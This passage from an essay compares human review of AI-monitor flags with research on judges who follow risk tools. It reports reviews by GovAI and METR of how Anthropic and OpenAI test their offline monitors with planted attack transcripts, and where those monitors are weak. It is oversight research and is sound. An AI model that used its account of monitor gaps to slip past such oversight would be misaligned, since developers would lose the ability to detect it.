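Most of what researchers know about judges comes from court records and from courts that agreed to take part in an experiment. Companies control the equivalent records for AI monitors. GovAI reviewed developers' public disclosures and knew of only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about their offline monitoring.

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with planted transcripts of attacks. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts passed the later filters and reached a person. Anthropic tested one filter on five transcripts, which is too few to establish that rate. OpenAI's main evidence was that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported. GovAI concluded that outsiders could not assess how well either company's whole system worked.

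If a monitor flags 80% of planted attacks, the filters pass on 90% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of the attacks that reach them, the system catches about 50% of the planted attacks. Without the figures for the filters and reviewers, an outsider could conclude only that the system catches between 0% and 80%.

GovAI therefore wants companies to publish the share of planted attacks that reach a reviewer and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. It also asks them to report how much of each kind of AI use they monitor and how long attacks go undetected. The results will mean little unless the planted attacks resemble real ones.

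These figures would show a lot about missed attacks but little about how much reviewers defer to the monitor, unless companies also published how often reviewers escalate harmless planted cases.

Both companies have published more since GovAI's review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on evaluations of its offline monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes a section on monitoring AI that the company uses internally.

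In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. They guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

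They also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would have overrated the monitor, and if reviewers inside the company overrate it too, they will be too easily reassured when it flags nothing. The finding doesn't show how well the people who read the flags perform.

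Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the greater access that the company has since announced for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

Companies sometimes redact such work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, but a study of flags could have the same problem, since transcripts of internal work contain many trade secrets. Redaction was a smaller problem for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR said that, apart from exceptions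 noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Counts would be easier to share than transcripts. A company could publish how many real and harmless planted cases its reviewers escalated, both with and without seeing the flag, and still not reveal what any agent was working on. An outside evaluator would have to choose or at least inspect the planted cases, because a company could make its reviewers look good by planting easy ones.

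### Which court findings carry over

The ratings below are judgements based on how flag review differs from a court's work. "Likely" means that what caused a finding in courts is probably present in flag review too, though the effect may be larger or smaller.

| Finding from courts | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeing the machine's verdict moves some decisions towards it** | Likely | Doctors and people judging lies also changed some decisions to match a machine. |
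| **Agreement rises by only about 6 percentage points** | Unlikely | Reviewers usually know less about a case beforehand than judges do. In the lie-detection experiment, the rise was about 16 points. |
| **The effect is larger in borderline cases** | Likely | A verdict rarely changes a decision that is already clear, and filters probably leave reviewers with many unclear cases. |
| **The effect fades over several years** | Unclear | Reviewers have fewer old habits to return to, and a developer may replace the monitor before any decline becomes visible. |
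| **Some people follow the machine far more than others** | Likely | The people who chose to buy the lie detector's verdict followed it much more often than those who saw it without asking. |
| **People who follow a recommendation can share the blame for a mistake** | Likely | A reviewer who escalates a false alarm can point to the flag. |
| **Overrides are mostly towards strictness** | Unlikely | A judge's most visible mistake is a release that ends badly, while a reviewer's is often a needless escalation. |
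| **Most judges' overrides are worse than the tool's own choices** | Unclear | Reviewers can sometimes check facts that the monitor lacks, but they may also dismiss flags to save trouble. |
| **Seeing the verdict does not clearly improve decisions** | Unclear | The PSA mostly repeats facts in the judge's file, whereas a monitor can point to a step the reviewer would have missed. Its flags may also be mostly false. |
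| **Judges could follow the tool more often without making the public less safe** | Unlikely | Following the tool more often meant jailing fewer people. Following a monitor more often means more investigations, many of them needless. |
| **Judges disregard explanations based on hypothetical changes** | Unclear | The finding comes from eight judges, and their legal training may explain it. Reviewers with a technical background may find such explanations more natural. |
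| **The same recommendation helps white defendants more than Black defendants** | Unlikely in this form | Agents have no race, though reviewers could treat the same flag differently depending on whose project it concerns. |
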